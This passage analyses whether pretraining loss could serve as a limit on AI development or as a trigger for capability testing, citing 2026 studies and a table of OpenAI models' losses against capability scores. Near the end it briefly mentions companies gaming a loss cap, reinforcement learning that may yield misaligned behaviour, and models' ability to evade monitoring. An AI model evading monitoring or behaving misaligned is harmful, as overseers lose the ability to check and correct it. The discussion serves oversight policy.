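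Loss has much less random error than a task score because every token is a trial, and the result is a probability instead of a pass or fail. Tokens from the same file are correlated, but if that correlation were 0.02, a million tokens in files of 1,000 would still give as much information as about 48,000 independent ones. Loss also changes more smoothly. If a model must get 20 steps right to complete a task, and its success rate at each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task triples from 12% to 36%, while its loss might fall only slightly.

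Loss also has systematic errors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on code from the company's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of this curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ord also pointed out that recent models train more on code, which would help them predict code in particular. Ivanov found that among open models, the results were similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other text.

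Comparisons of loss between companies are less reliable, because models divide text into tokens differently and each company uses its own test data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different collections of text, so they could not compare them by loss on a fixed dataset. They used task scores instead, which are noisier. They found that better data improved the efficiency of pre-training 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs improved it only 3.7-fold. Much of the progress therefore comes from changes in data, which make losses hard to compare. Checkpoints from a single run on the same mixture of data avoid most of this problem.

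Loss provides almost no information about a particular danger. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Figures reported by oaoage, which use scores from Anthropic's capability index, show that a limit on loss would not even rank models correctly by general ability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
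|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. Pachocki would presumably reply that such methods mostly harness intelligence that pre-training has already produced. That may be true, but a developer deciding whether to pause needs to know what the model can do after those methods are applied.

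Limits on loss could also change how developers train. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives two objections from Kaplan. A company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Ivanov gives an extreme example of the first problem, a model that never outputs the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity however capable it is. On the second problem, Ivanov estimates that open models with a fixed perplexity improve 52% as fast as the best open models do overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, especially once a cap had pushed companies towards other methods.

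Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more closely related than loss to the dangers that matter, but measuring the first two requires testing models on tasks, which brings back the elicitation and contamination problems that loss avoids.

Loss is probably most useful for deciding when to run the other tests. It reflects better data and algorithms as well as more computing power, so during pre-training it is a better basis for scheduling tests than compute alone. If OpenAI had run a full set of dangerous-capability tests each time the loss of its newest model fell by 0.02, it would have tested about every 11 months at the old pace and every seven weeks at the pace of 2026. During reinforcement learning, a developer would need a different measure, because pre-training loss does not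 reflect the abilities a model gains at that stage.
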